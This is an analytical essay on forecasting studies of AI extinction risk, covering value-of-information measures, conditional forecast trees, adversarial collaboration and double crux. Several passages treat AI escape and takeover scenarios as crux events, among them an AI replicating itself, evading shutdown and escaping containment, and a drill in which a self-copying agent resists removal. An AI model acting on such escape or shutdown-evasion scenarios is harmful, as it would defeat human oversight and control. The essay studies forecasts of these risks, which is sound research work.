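Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because they think going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. But the first change has a divergence of about 0.00017 and the second about 0.0015, so the second still counts nearly nine times as much. Squaring the changes in percentage points would make it count 900 times as much. The order reverses only when each divergence is divided by its maximum, the starting entropy, which gives 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. POM VOI therefore fits the researchers' stated reason better than VOI does.

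Roche and Shogenji defend logarithms on more principled grounds, arguing that only the logarithmic score both rewards people for reporting their real probabilities and always favors whoever gave the true answer a higher probability. But this argument works only for questions with three or more possible answers. For a yes-or-no question such as U, other scores also have both properties, including the Brier score, which squares the forecaster's error. So the choice of logarithms here is a judgment about how much small probabilities should matter.

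Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic whose forecast is 1%. The skeptic sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise the forecast to 3.37%, and would lower it to 0.41% if the event didn't happen. The question of whether the event will happen has a POM VOI of about 9.5%, the median for the skeptics' individual best questions.

POM VOI has its own drawback, which is that it doesn't correct for misplaced confidence. A forecaster who is overconfident at one in a million has almost no uncertainty by this measure, so they can learn very little even from a question that removes half of it. The measure is a good way to find out what someone's forecast depends on, but not whether the forecast is reasonable.

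Both studies score each person separately and then combine the scores, so readers cannot recompute a group's POM VOI from its typical forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues mostly report means, which one very high score can pull up, while Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report medians, so a group score of 3% in one study is not directly comparable with 3% in the other.

### Relative risk and the share of the risk

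POM VOI combines two facts about a question into one number. It helps to separate them, because a load-bearing premise has to pass a test on each.

The relative risk is P(U|C) / P(U), the factor by which a forecast rises if C happens. Alice's is 1.4. The second quantity is the share of the risk that passes through C:

P(C|U) = P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U)

This is the probability that C happened, given that the catastrophe did. For Alice it is 0.35 × 0.28 / 0.20, or 49%. She expects AI to have copied itself by 2030 in about half of the futures in which it causes a catastrophe.

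The share is also P(C) times the relative risk. Because it can't exceed 100%, it gives the ceiling behind the interviewers' 10% rule:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

The ceiling matters more for lower forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues imagine someone called Adeeb, who gives U a probability of one in a million. If Adeeb is consistent, he must think there is at most a one in a thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his forecast to 0.1%.

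The table scores forecaster A, whose 0.13% forecast depends on the shutdown belief, and forecaster B, whose 0.13% comes from five conditions. The other three rows are for people whose forecasts are also about 0.13%.

| Event C | P(C) | Forecast if C happens | Relative risk | Share of the risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shutdown belief proves false | 0.2% | 67% | 500 | 100% | 88% |
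| One of two independent defeaters fails | 4.5% | 3% | 22 | 100% | 41% |
| One of B's five conditions comes true | 28.6% | 0.45% | 3.5 | 100% | 16% |
| A rare event opens one route among several | 0.04% | 67% | 500 | 20% | 15% |
| A one-in-a-million discovery | 0.0001% | 50% | nearly 400 | 0.04% | 0.03% |

A would learn nearly everything from one answer, but to reach the same 88%, B would have to learn whether all five conditions will come true.

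A and B have the same share, and a high share can be trivial. If AI causes a catastrophe in 2080, the sun certainly rose in 2079, but nobody's forecast depends on that. A share is informative only if it is well above P(C), or equivalently, if the relative risk is well above 1.

POM VOI can't replace the two tests, because the third and fourth rows have almost the same score for different reasons. B's condition is necessary for catastrophe but moves the forecast only a little when it comes true. The rare event would move the forecast 500-fold, but 80% of that forecaster's risk comes from other sources. Neither forecaster has a load-bearing premise, which requires both a high share and a high relative risk.

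Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they decide which parts of a reactor matter most for safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* says the two measures in common use are Fussell-Vesely and Risk Achievement Worth. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that the first measures how often a system's failure contributes to the risk, and the second how much higher the risk would be without that system. These closely resemble the share and the relative risk. The NRC cautions that different importance measures give different insights, and leaves the final classification of each part to a panel of experts.

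If the share is exactly 100%, then P(U|not C) is exactly zero. Rosenberg and colleagues considered such forecasts highly implausible for their questions, assumed they were mistakes, and discarded them. Of 647 sets of answers, they removed seven because P(U|not C) was exactly 0% or 100%, and another six because the numbers were impossible. Their assumption is probably right, since few events before 2030 could rule out a catastrophe for the rest of the century. But the same rule would have removed A's answers, and an absolute common-mode defeater is what someone studying low forecasts would want to find. Anyone reusing the method for that purpose should ask people about such answers before discarding them.

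### Red flags

Sometimes the ranking should ignore how likely an event is. Rosenberg and colleagues ignore likelihood when they list red flags, along with "green flags", which would lower a forecast. Someone deciding which warning signs to monitor needs this kind of list, because an unlikely event can still be worth watching for.

One of the skeptics' red flags was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would be at least ten times as bad. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% after such a pair but gave it only about a 0.2% chance. For someone who held all three forecasts, the relative risk would be 13 and the share under 3%.

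That person's POM VOI would be roughly 0.5%. The skeptics' actual median was lower, at 0.01%, because the three median forecasts came from different people.

A red flag can also be a load-bearing premise. For example, the failure of A's shutdown belief is both, because A's forecast includes no other source of risk.

### Scoring a disagreement

VOI is about one person. For two people who disagree, Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much less the two are expected to disagree once they know the answer to a question.

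They measure disagreement with the same divergence, taken in both directions and added together. The first part is what one person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. The second part is the same with the roles reversed. VOD is then:

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

C is a convergent crux if the result is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. Dividing the result by the present disagreement gives POM VOD.

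The formula needs a single P(C), but the two people usually have different ones. The researchers convert both probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root. Their example uses Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who is concerned (both names are aliases). C is the event that METR (a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar organization finds by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Blake gives C a 15% chance, which is odds of 0.176 to 1. Yael gives it 31.5%, or 0.460 to 1. The square root of the product is 0.285 to 1, which is a probability of 22.17%.

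| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | Two-way divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If C happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If C doesn't happen | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Average, with P(C) at 22.17% | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The divergence falls from 0.493 to 0.466, which gives a VOD of about 0.026 and a POM VOD of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink to 21.48 points on average, but a plain weighted average gives about 21.7. They seem to have applied the 5.35% reduction in divergence to the original gap of 22.7 points. The mistake is small, since the expected narrowing is about 1.0 point instead of 1.2.

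The gap shrinks on average only because the calculation uses a P(C) of 22% instead of Yael's 31.5%. Blake's forecast hardly changes either way, so the gap depends almost entirely on Yael's. A positive finding would push the two further apart, and a negative one would bring them closer. By Yael's own probabilities these effects cancel and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael, like Alice, can't coherently expect to move in a particular direction.

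If Blake had given C a 50% chance and no other answer had changed, the combined probability would have been 40%. The expected gap would then have grown to 23.7 points, making the study's best convergent crux a divergent one for this pair. So VOD depends on how the two people disagree about the probability of C, as well as on how C would change their forecasts.

A and forecaster D disagree only about how likely A's shutdown belief is to fail, so that belief is an ideal convergent crux for them, with a POM VOD of 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of one person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would go below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. The question of whether such growth will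 happen has a POM VOD of 99.3%.

A question can also have a high VOD while one of the two people learns nothing from it. In another of the study's examples, the pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The optimist's forecast is 1% overall, but would rise to 60% if someone built it. The question has no VOI for the pessimist, but its POM VOD is about 40%, because one of its two answers would raise the optimist's forecast to match the pessimist's.

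That example also shows a problem with averaging the two people's values of P(C). The pessimist is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive and the optimist is 99% sure that it won't, so the formula uses 50%, which neither of them believes. By the optimist's own probabilities, the answer should increase the disagreement from 1.28 to about 1.52. An optimist who spent time on the question because of its high VOD would be relying on a probability they consider absurd. Averaging is still reasonable for outside researchers who don't know which of the two is right.

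A more revealing calculation by Rosenberg and colleagues combines one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's P(C). For the median skeptic, the METR question has a VOI of 0.00000076. With the concerned group's P(C), the VOI is 0.000091, about 120 times as high. The concerned participants could reasonably tell the skeptics that they will be more surprised than they expect, and offer them a bet.

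### Information that changes no decision

Economists and decision analysts use "value of information" differently, to mean how much better a person's decisions would turn out with the information, usually measured in money. Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced this idea in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*. In the classic example, there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit unless its owner buys an umbrella.

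Say the umbrella costs $20 and protects the suit completely. Going without it means an expected loss of $50, so the owner should buy it. A perfect weather forecast would let the owner buy it only if rain was coming, at an expected cost of $2, so the forecast would be worth $18.

Now suppose that the only forecast available is a rough one, equally likely to change the chance of rain to 5% or 15%. Its POM VOI is about 4.5%, more than twice that of Alice's question. But the umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance of rain is above 4%, so the owner will buy it either way and the forecast is worth nothing. If the chance of rain starts at 4.5% and the forecast will change it to 3% or 6%, POM VOI is only about 1.5%. But this forecast is worth $2.50, because half of the time it will save the owner from buying an umbrella that isn't worth its price.

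The kind of VOI in the two studies has a separate history in statistics. In 1956, Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the information it provides when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which the decision is which probabilities to report and the payoff is the logarithmic score. That is a fair description of a forecaster's job, but not of the job of a government, which has to choose between policies.

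One of the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". A question whose answer could move that participant from 1% to 25% would have a relative risk of 25. It might explain a lot about the forecast, but it wouldn't change the policy response the participant wanted.

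## What did conditional trees on AI extinction find?

The skeptical superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harms caused by AI most informative, while the concerned experts got more from questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues collected ratings of 15 questions from eight superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%. Eleven experts, whose average was 16.8%, rated 13 of the same questions, though only four to six of them rated each one.

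The table gives average answers for nine of the questions, with the year by which each event has to happen.

| Event | Superforecasters' P(C) | Relative risk | POM VOI | Experts' P(C) | Relative risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, ineffectual response (2050) | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked | | |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
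| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (2030) | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, poor safety indicators (2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (2070) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
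| AI matches human intelligence (2040) | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods on its own (2030) | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |

The experts' top question resolves positively if, by 2070, no AI system both does very well on tests of knowledge and programming and convinces safety researchers that it is truly aligned. Their second resolves positively if two conditions hold just after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. Most of an expert panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress must be giving AI safety much less attention than it gave Covid in 2021.

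Experts found the questions with later dates far more informative than the 2030 questions, with an average POM VOI of 5.9% compared with 0.63% (p = .043). The difference remained when the researchers left out any one question or expert. For superforecasters, the two averages were nearly equal, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

Part of the experts' pattern may come from overlap between this question and the ultimate question. If AI killed everyone in 2055, there would probably be no aligned system in 2070. An expert who fears an early catastrophe could therefore give this question a high score partly because a positive answer includes cases where the catastrophe has already happened. That would make the question less useful as a warning sign.

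### Where the two groups disagreed

McCaslin and colleagues pick out four questions on which they think superforecasters and experts had nearly opposite opinions. Out of 13 questions, superforecasters ranked the one on pathogens fourth and experts ranked it twelfth. Superforecasters ranked the question on human-level AI twelfth and experts ranked it third. "Nearly opposite" is a bit strong for the other two. Experts ranked the lack of an aligned system first, but superforecasters ranked it seventh, which is the middle of the list. Superforecasters ranked AI purchasing last and experts ranked it seventh.

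The most useful question for understanding low forecasts is whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, meaning that a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students from leading universities on a two-hour exam designed to favor the students. Superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than not, but on average their forecast of extinction wouldn't change if it happened. So their low forecasts don't seem to depend on AI remaining less capable than people.

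The lack of an aligned system would make experts more worried but superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built any artificial general intelligence, aligned or not. If so, the groups gave different answers partly because they were imagining different futures.

On pathogens, the superforecasters' forecasts would nearly double, while the experts' would fall slightly. The researchers suggest that such questions may shift superforecasters' forecasts because they concern only whether the means of causing harm exist, not whether anyone would use them. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the experts would become less worried. Only five experts answered, so the fall in their forecasts may be due to chance.

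Three questions ranked in the top half for both groups: administrative disempowerment, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and high investment with poor safety indicators. The 10.19% for the last of these makes it look stronger than it is. Because some people give high scores to everything, the researchers also compared each score with the same person's average. By that measure, high investment fell from second to eighth among experts, and administrative disempowerment rose to first.

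No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group. For superforecasters, every p-value was 1 after correction for the number of comparisons, and the smallest for experts was .638. Replying to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute also warned against reading too much into any particular number.

### The person behind the 3.55%

No consistent forecaster could hold both of the superforecasters' average estimates for administrative disempowerment. A 16% chance of the event and a 13-fold increase in risk if it happens would mean that more than 200% of the risk (16% × 13) passes through the event. The averages combine people who think the event fairly likely but unimportant with one person who thinks it very unlikely but extremely important.

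That person forecast extinction at 0.1% and gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance. If disempowerment happened, their extinction forecast would rise a hundredfold, to 10%. Scenarios that include the event therefore contribute 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, which is half of the original forecast. If 2030 passed without the event, the forecast would fall to about 0.05%.

The score follows from the same formulas as Alice's. The rise to 10% has a divergence of 0.159, and the fall to 0.05% has one of only 0.000066:

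VOI = 0.005 × 0.159 + 0.995 × 0.000066 ≈ 0.00086

The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is 0.00343, so the value of information is 25% of the maximum (POM VOI). This is well below the 88% for forecaster A's shutdown belief but above the 16% for one of forecaster B's conditions.

This is the clearest published sign that a real person's low forecast of AI extinction depends heavily on one premise. The case is less extreme than A's, because half of the risk comes from elsewhere. The numbers also don't show what the premise is. The person might believe that institutions won't let AI systems control people's access to money, votes or travel, or that people would quickly reverse such control. McCaslin and colleagues don't report the person's reasons, but they checked the answers and thought they were genuine rather than a mistake such as a misplaced decimal point.

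The other seven superforecasters gave the event an average probability of 18%, but their average relative risk was about 1. Three of them wouldn't change their forecasts, and one would lower theirs. Without the one strong answer, the question's average POM VOI would be about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

A tree interview with this person would probably have missed the event because of the 10% rule. The question came from an expert's interview. This is a good reason to show skeptics events that other people have proposed, as in the tree swap Hickman suggests.

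It isn't clear how stable this dependence was. In the one-minute survey two months earlier, the same person's forecast seemed to depend heavily on a different question, the one about pathogens, which had a POM VOI of 43%. Administrative disempowerment had a POM VOI of just 1.8% in that survey, although its wording was the same. The pathogen question's POM VOI later fell to 1.2%, perhaps because the researchers had rewritten it.

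The superforecasters' top question, about a million deaths, also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues don't break down that person's answer or say whether the same person was behind both results. They defend using averages that a single answer can dominate, on the grounds that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one.

They are right for anyone looking for the premises on which a forecast depends, because a median would hide these people. The researchers used medians for the superforecasters in their first filter, which eliminated the million-deaths question even though that question's average POM VOI in that round was 6.82%.

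### Sixteen possible futures

The superforecasters' full tree covers every combination of four events: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a million deaths with an ineffectual response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. The combined forecast of extinction at the start was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey.

The forecast would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events occurred, and 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3%, if none did. Even after all four events, the superforecasters would on average be less worried than the experts already were.

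Multiplying the four average relative risks from the earlier survey would have raised the starting probability of 0.94% about 1,400 times, to well over 100%. The product is too large because the events overlap and because the earlier averages gave the hundredfold rise from 0.1% as much weight as anyone else's answer. The combined tree gives more weight to people with higher forecasts.

A simplified version of the tree shows only pathogens and the million deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, and on that branch their forecast rises from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither happens, it roughly halves. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18%, so the worst branch accounts for only about a fifth of the 0.94% total. The group's forecast doesn't appear to depend on this pair of events the way one member's forecast depended on administrative disempowerment.

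However, the combined tree may not represent anyone's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the scenarios separately from the forecasts within them, which can produce a higher risk than anyone believes. Suppose one person gives an event a 0.5% chance and extinction a 10% chance if it happens, while another gives the event an 18% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance if it happens. Their estimates of the risk of extinction through the event are 0.05% and 0.018%, which average 0.034%. But their average probability for the event is 9.25% and their average forecast of extinction after it is 5.05%. Multiplying these gives 0.47%, about 14 times the average of their actual estimates.

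Something like this probably raised the tree's starting point. Based on the individual forecasts the researchers describe, the simple average for the seven people was at most about 0.8%, which is below the tree's 0.94%.

The researchers show three questions side by side for the experts, who have no full tree. Administrative disempowerment would raise the experts' average forecast from 17% to about 32%. If no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, the experts' average would fall to about 10%, roughly what the superforecasters' forecast would be after all four warnings.

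### Were the questions nine times better?

The study's main claim for its method is that the interview questions resolving by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Only superforecasters took part in the comparison.

The published scores for 2030 average about 1.2% for seven interview questions and 0.12% for six platform questions. Without the answer from the person with the 25% score, the interview average would fall by about a third, to roughly 0.8%, which is still more than six times the platform average.

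A bigger problem is that the researchers selected the platform questions mainly because they had many participants. One asked whether AI would be able to make a full-length film from a prompt by 2028, and another whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster. Both scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms aren't looking for questions that are informative about extinction, so it shouldn't be surprising that a deliberate search did better.

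Most of the interview questions, by contrast, had already passed the first filter, which relied partly on the same superforecasters. Nobody filtered the 265 platform questions this way. Some of them look promising, including one on whether an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032 and another on whether an AI will escape containment by 2029, but these weren't among the ten that the superforecasters rated.

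The two low-ranked interview questions picked at random scored 0.02% (on AI purchasing) and 0.26% (on declining institutions). Their average is 0.14%, almost the same as the 0.12% average for all ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but the interview questions' advantage may come as much from filtering as from interviewing experts. A fairer test would put the platform questions through the same filter and then compare the best of each set.

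The experts' ratings also give some reason for doubt. The experts rated only two platform questions. One, on human-level AI, ranked third out of 13, ahead of most of the interview questions. The other, on whether an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030, ranked last.

There is better evidence that the interviews produced new topics, though new questions aren't necessarily informative. About 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions were for harms caused by AI, compared with 7% of those on the platform questions. One of the researchers compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the platform questions and judged that the questions fully or mostly covered only two.

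All of these scores measure how much people predict they would change their minds. Dai and colleagues could check their AI-written questions against actual changes in market prices, but most of the events in the tree study are years or decades away. Someone who says an event would move them from 0.1% to 10% might move only to 1% when it happens, or find a reason not to move at all.

McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of methods, expect that a larger study would produce significantly different results, and advise against treating the comparison as decisive. That caution is appropriate for the group rankings. The single respondent's case is less limited by sample size, since one person is enough to show that a low forecast can depend heavily on one event, though not to show how common this is.

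To get more forecasts, McCaslin and colleagues opened a public series on Metaculus in August 2024, with the extinction question, four of the indicator questions, and conditional questions linking them. The extinction question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (posted by the user lbiii, 2024), shows a forecast of 2% from 76 people.

The public conditional forecasts are less useful. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a thinly traded play-money market, put the chance of extinction at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. It also put the chance at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they don't, and at 13% if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. An overall forecast has to lie between the two conditional forecasts in each pair.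 Only 13% fits both the shutdown and revenue pairs, and it would require the revenue growth to be certain and the shutdown impossible.

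## What happens when opponents look for a crux together?

Each tree interview was with one person, and most of the events came from people with high forecasts. The two sides can also search for a crux together. Psychologists have a formal procedure for this, called adversarial collaboration, and a nonprofit that teaches reasoning has a more conversational one, called double crux. The Forecasting Research Institute modeled its other study of AI risk on adversarial collaboration. People with low and high forecasts spent eight weeks looking for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds.

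### Agreeing on the test in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design experiments together. Usually, each side runs the experiments it prefers and publishes critiques of the other's work. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks opponents to describe each other's positions in a way both consider fair. They must also agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds, and publish the results together whoever turns out to be right.

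The project credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal corrected this claim, because Edwin Locke had already done much the same with two other opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a famous mistake. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake also appears when one group estimates how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers" and another group estimates how many are "bank tellers and feminists".

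Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category. Hertwig thought some had misread "and", taking the phrase to cover everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, much as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers both groups. He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", and predicted that it would remove the mistake. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the neutral arbiter, collected the data.

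| Average estimate out of 100 women | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction came true in the first experiment. Hertwig suspected that an extra item on the form, about high school teachers, was causing the mistake, so the second experiment left that item out. The mistake then disappeared with the clearer wording, which surprised Kahneman. He added five extra items for the third experiment, and the mistake came back.

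The two still disagreed at the end, but Hertwig accepted that misreading "and" was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions prevent it. FORRT's replication database entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, who found the mistake again in the Linda problem but found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

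Mellers and colleagues based a protocol on their experience. Before the first study, each side should say which results would change its mind at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it didn't expect. The arbiter writes this down so nobody can misremember it. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one opponent if the other backs out.

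Complete changes of mind seem to be rare. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. No one thought the results favored the opponent's position over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so these figures probably make the method look more effective than it is.

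Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The closest equivalent is to record each side's conditional forecasts now and wait to see what happens. Applying the method to AI therefore produces a list of tests whose results won't be known for years.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux for conversations between two people. Each person looks for a belief they hold that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. A double crux is a single belief that would change one person's mind if it were true and the other's if it were false. Once they find one, they can stop arguing about everything else and investigate it. If they can't check it directly, they look for evidence about it that they can check.

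The procedure is loose. CFAR called its explanation a folk recipe and said several people were still experimenting with the details. In *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien called the material preliminary and tentative.

Suppose forecaster A, at 0.13%, looks for a crux with forecaster D, at 20%. They disagree only about how likely A's shutdown belief is to be false.

D begins with engineered pathogens. Proof that an out-of-control system would succeed by this route would raise D's forecast to 30% but A's only to 0.2%, so it isn't a crux for A.

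A then names the shutdown belief. This is a double crux, because A's forecast would rise sharply if the belief proved false and D's would fall to zero if it proved true.

Next they ask why A is so much more confident in the premise than D is. A has been picturing a data center where somebody can cut the power, while D has been picturing copies of the system on rented computers in forty countries. Their disagreement has narrowed to whether people could find and delete every copy of a system that had already escaped.

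A and D can't wait until 2100 to find out, so they design a drill. An evaluator will release a harmless AI agent that copies itself around a closed network of 10,000 computers, and defenders will have 30 days to remove it. A gives the copies a 1% chance of surviving, and D gives them 40%. Before the drill, each writes down what their forecast of extinction would be after either result.

| | A's forecast | D's forecast |
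|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.13% | 20% |
| Some copies survive | 6.7% | 40% |
| Defenders remove every copy | 0.07% | 6.7% |

Learning whether the shutdown belief is true would end the disagreement. The drill would only provide evidence about that belief, so A and D would still disagree afterwards. If the copies survive, both forecasts rise and the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 33, although D's forecast is then only six times A's instead of 150 times. If the defenders win, the gap shrinks to less than 7 points, almost entirely because D's forecast falls.

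A and D are also unusually easy to help, since their views of the risk differ in only one number. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan recommends the technique for cases that are fairly friendly too. In one, two founders disagree about what their startup should focus on. In another, two people in the effective altruism movement disagree about whether to do good directly or earn money to donate.

Opponents who trust different kinds of evidence may have a harder time finding a crux. One asks for an argument that the other has missed, the other asks for a demonstration, and each proposed crux leads them back to the question of what should count as a reason. Forecaster B, who relies on five separate conditions, has no single belief to offer D as a crux.

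### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Rosenberg's team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The team chose people from both camps who seemed likely to collaborate well.

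The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

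Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and then proposed cruxes. The research team moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion turned combative.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team turned roughly 11 of the best into questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each one. The most promising of these led to four questions written with more care, which took about an hour each.

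The skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, so nearly all of the five-point narrowing came from the concerned side. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. Five skeptics raised their forecasts because they had actually changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of the change can be credited to the skeptics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had come out in March, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said that policy responses had made them more hopeful, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability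 from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so the effects of the news and the debate can't be properly separated.

### Could each side state the other's case?

A natural explanation for the lack of movement is that the two sides hadn't understood each other. To check, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

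Each side summarized the other's views mostly accurately. Concerned participants correctly reported the skeptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported that their opponents think that alignment is difficult, that progress has been fast, and that competition discourages caution.

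Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern is precaution, the idea that a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is improbable. The researchers' list of the skeptics' own arguments also includes two that are missing from the concerned group's version. These are that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. A few concerned participants did mention delays in putting AI to use, but the omissions still matter because the researchers think timing and the goals of AI systems account for much of the disagreement.

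People can repeat an argument without seeing why someone else finds it convincing. The researchers themselves judged how similar the summaries were. A stricter test would have asked skeptics to try to tell a concerned participant's summary from a real skeptic's. Some people on each side also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three weren't.

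Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement as an explanation in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right. The skeptics had already taken part in one long tournament without becoming very worried, so they may have been harder to persuade than other superforecasters. But 80 hours is a lot of time to spend on a question, and it is hard to believe that clearer explanations of the arguments would have moved the skeptics to 20%.

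### What each side would watch for by 2030

The participants' conditional forecasts show which events they expected to matter. The table gives medians for eight of the questions. Each column's median is calculated separately, so a row doesn't necessarily describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' P(C) | Skeptics' P(U given C) | Skeptics' POM VOI | Concerned P(C) | Concerned P(U given C) | Concerned POM VOI |
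|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.90% | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 1.15% | 30% | 28% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 3% | 0.10% | 0% | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
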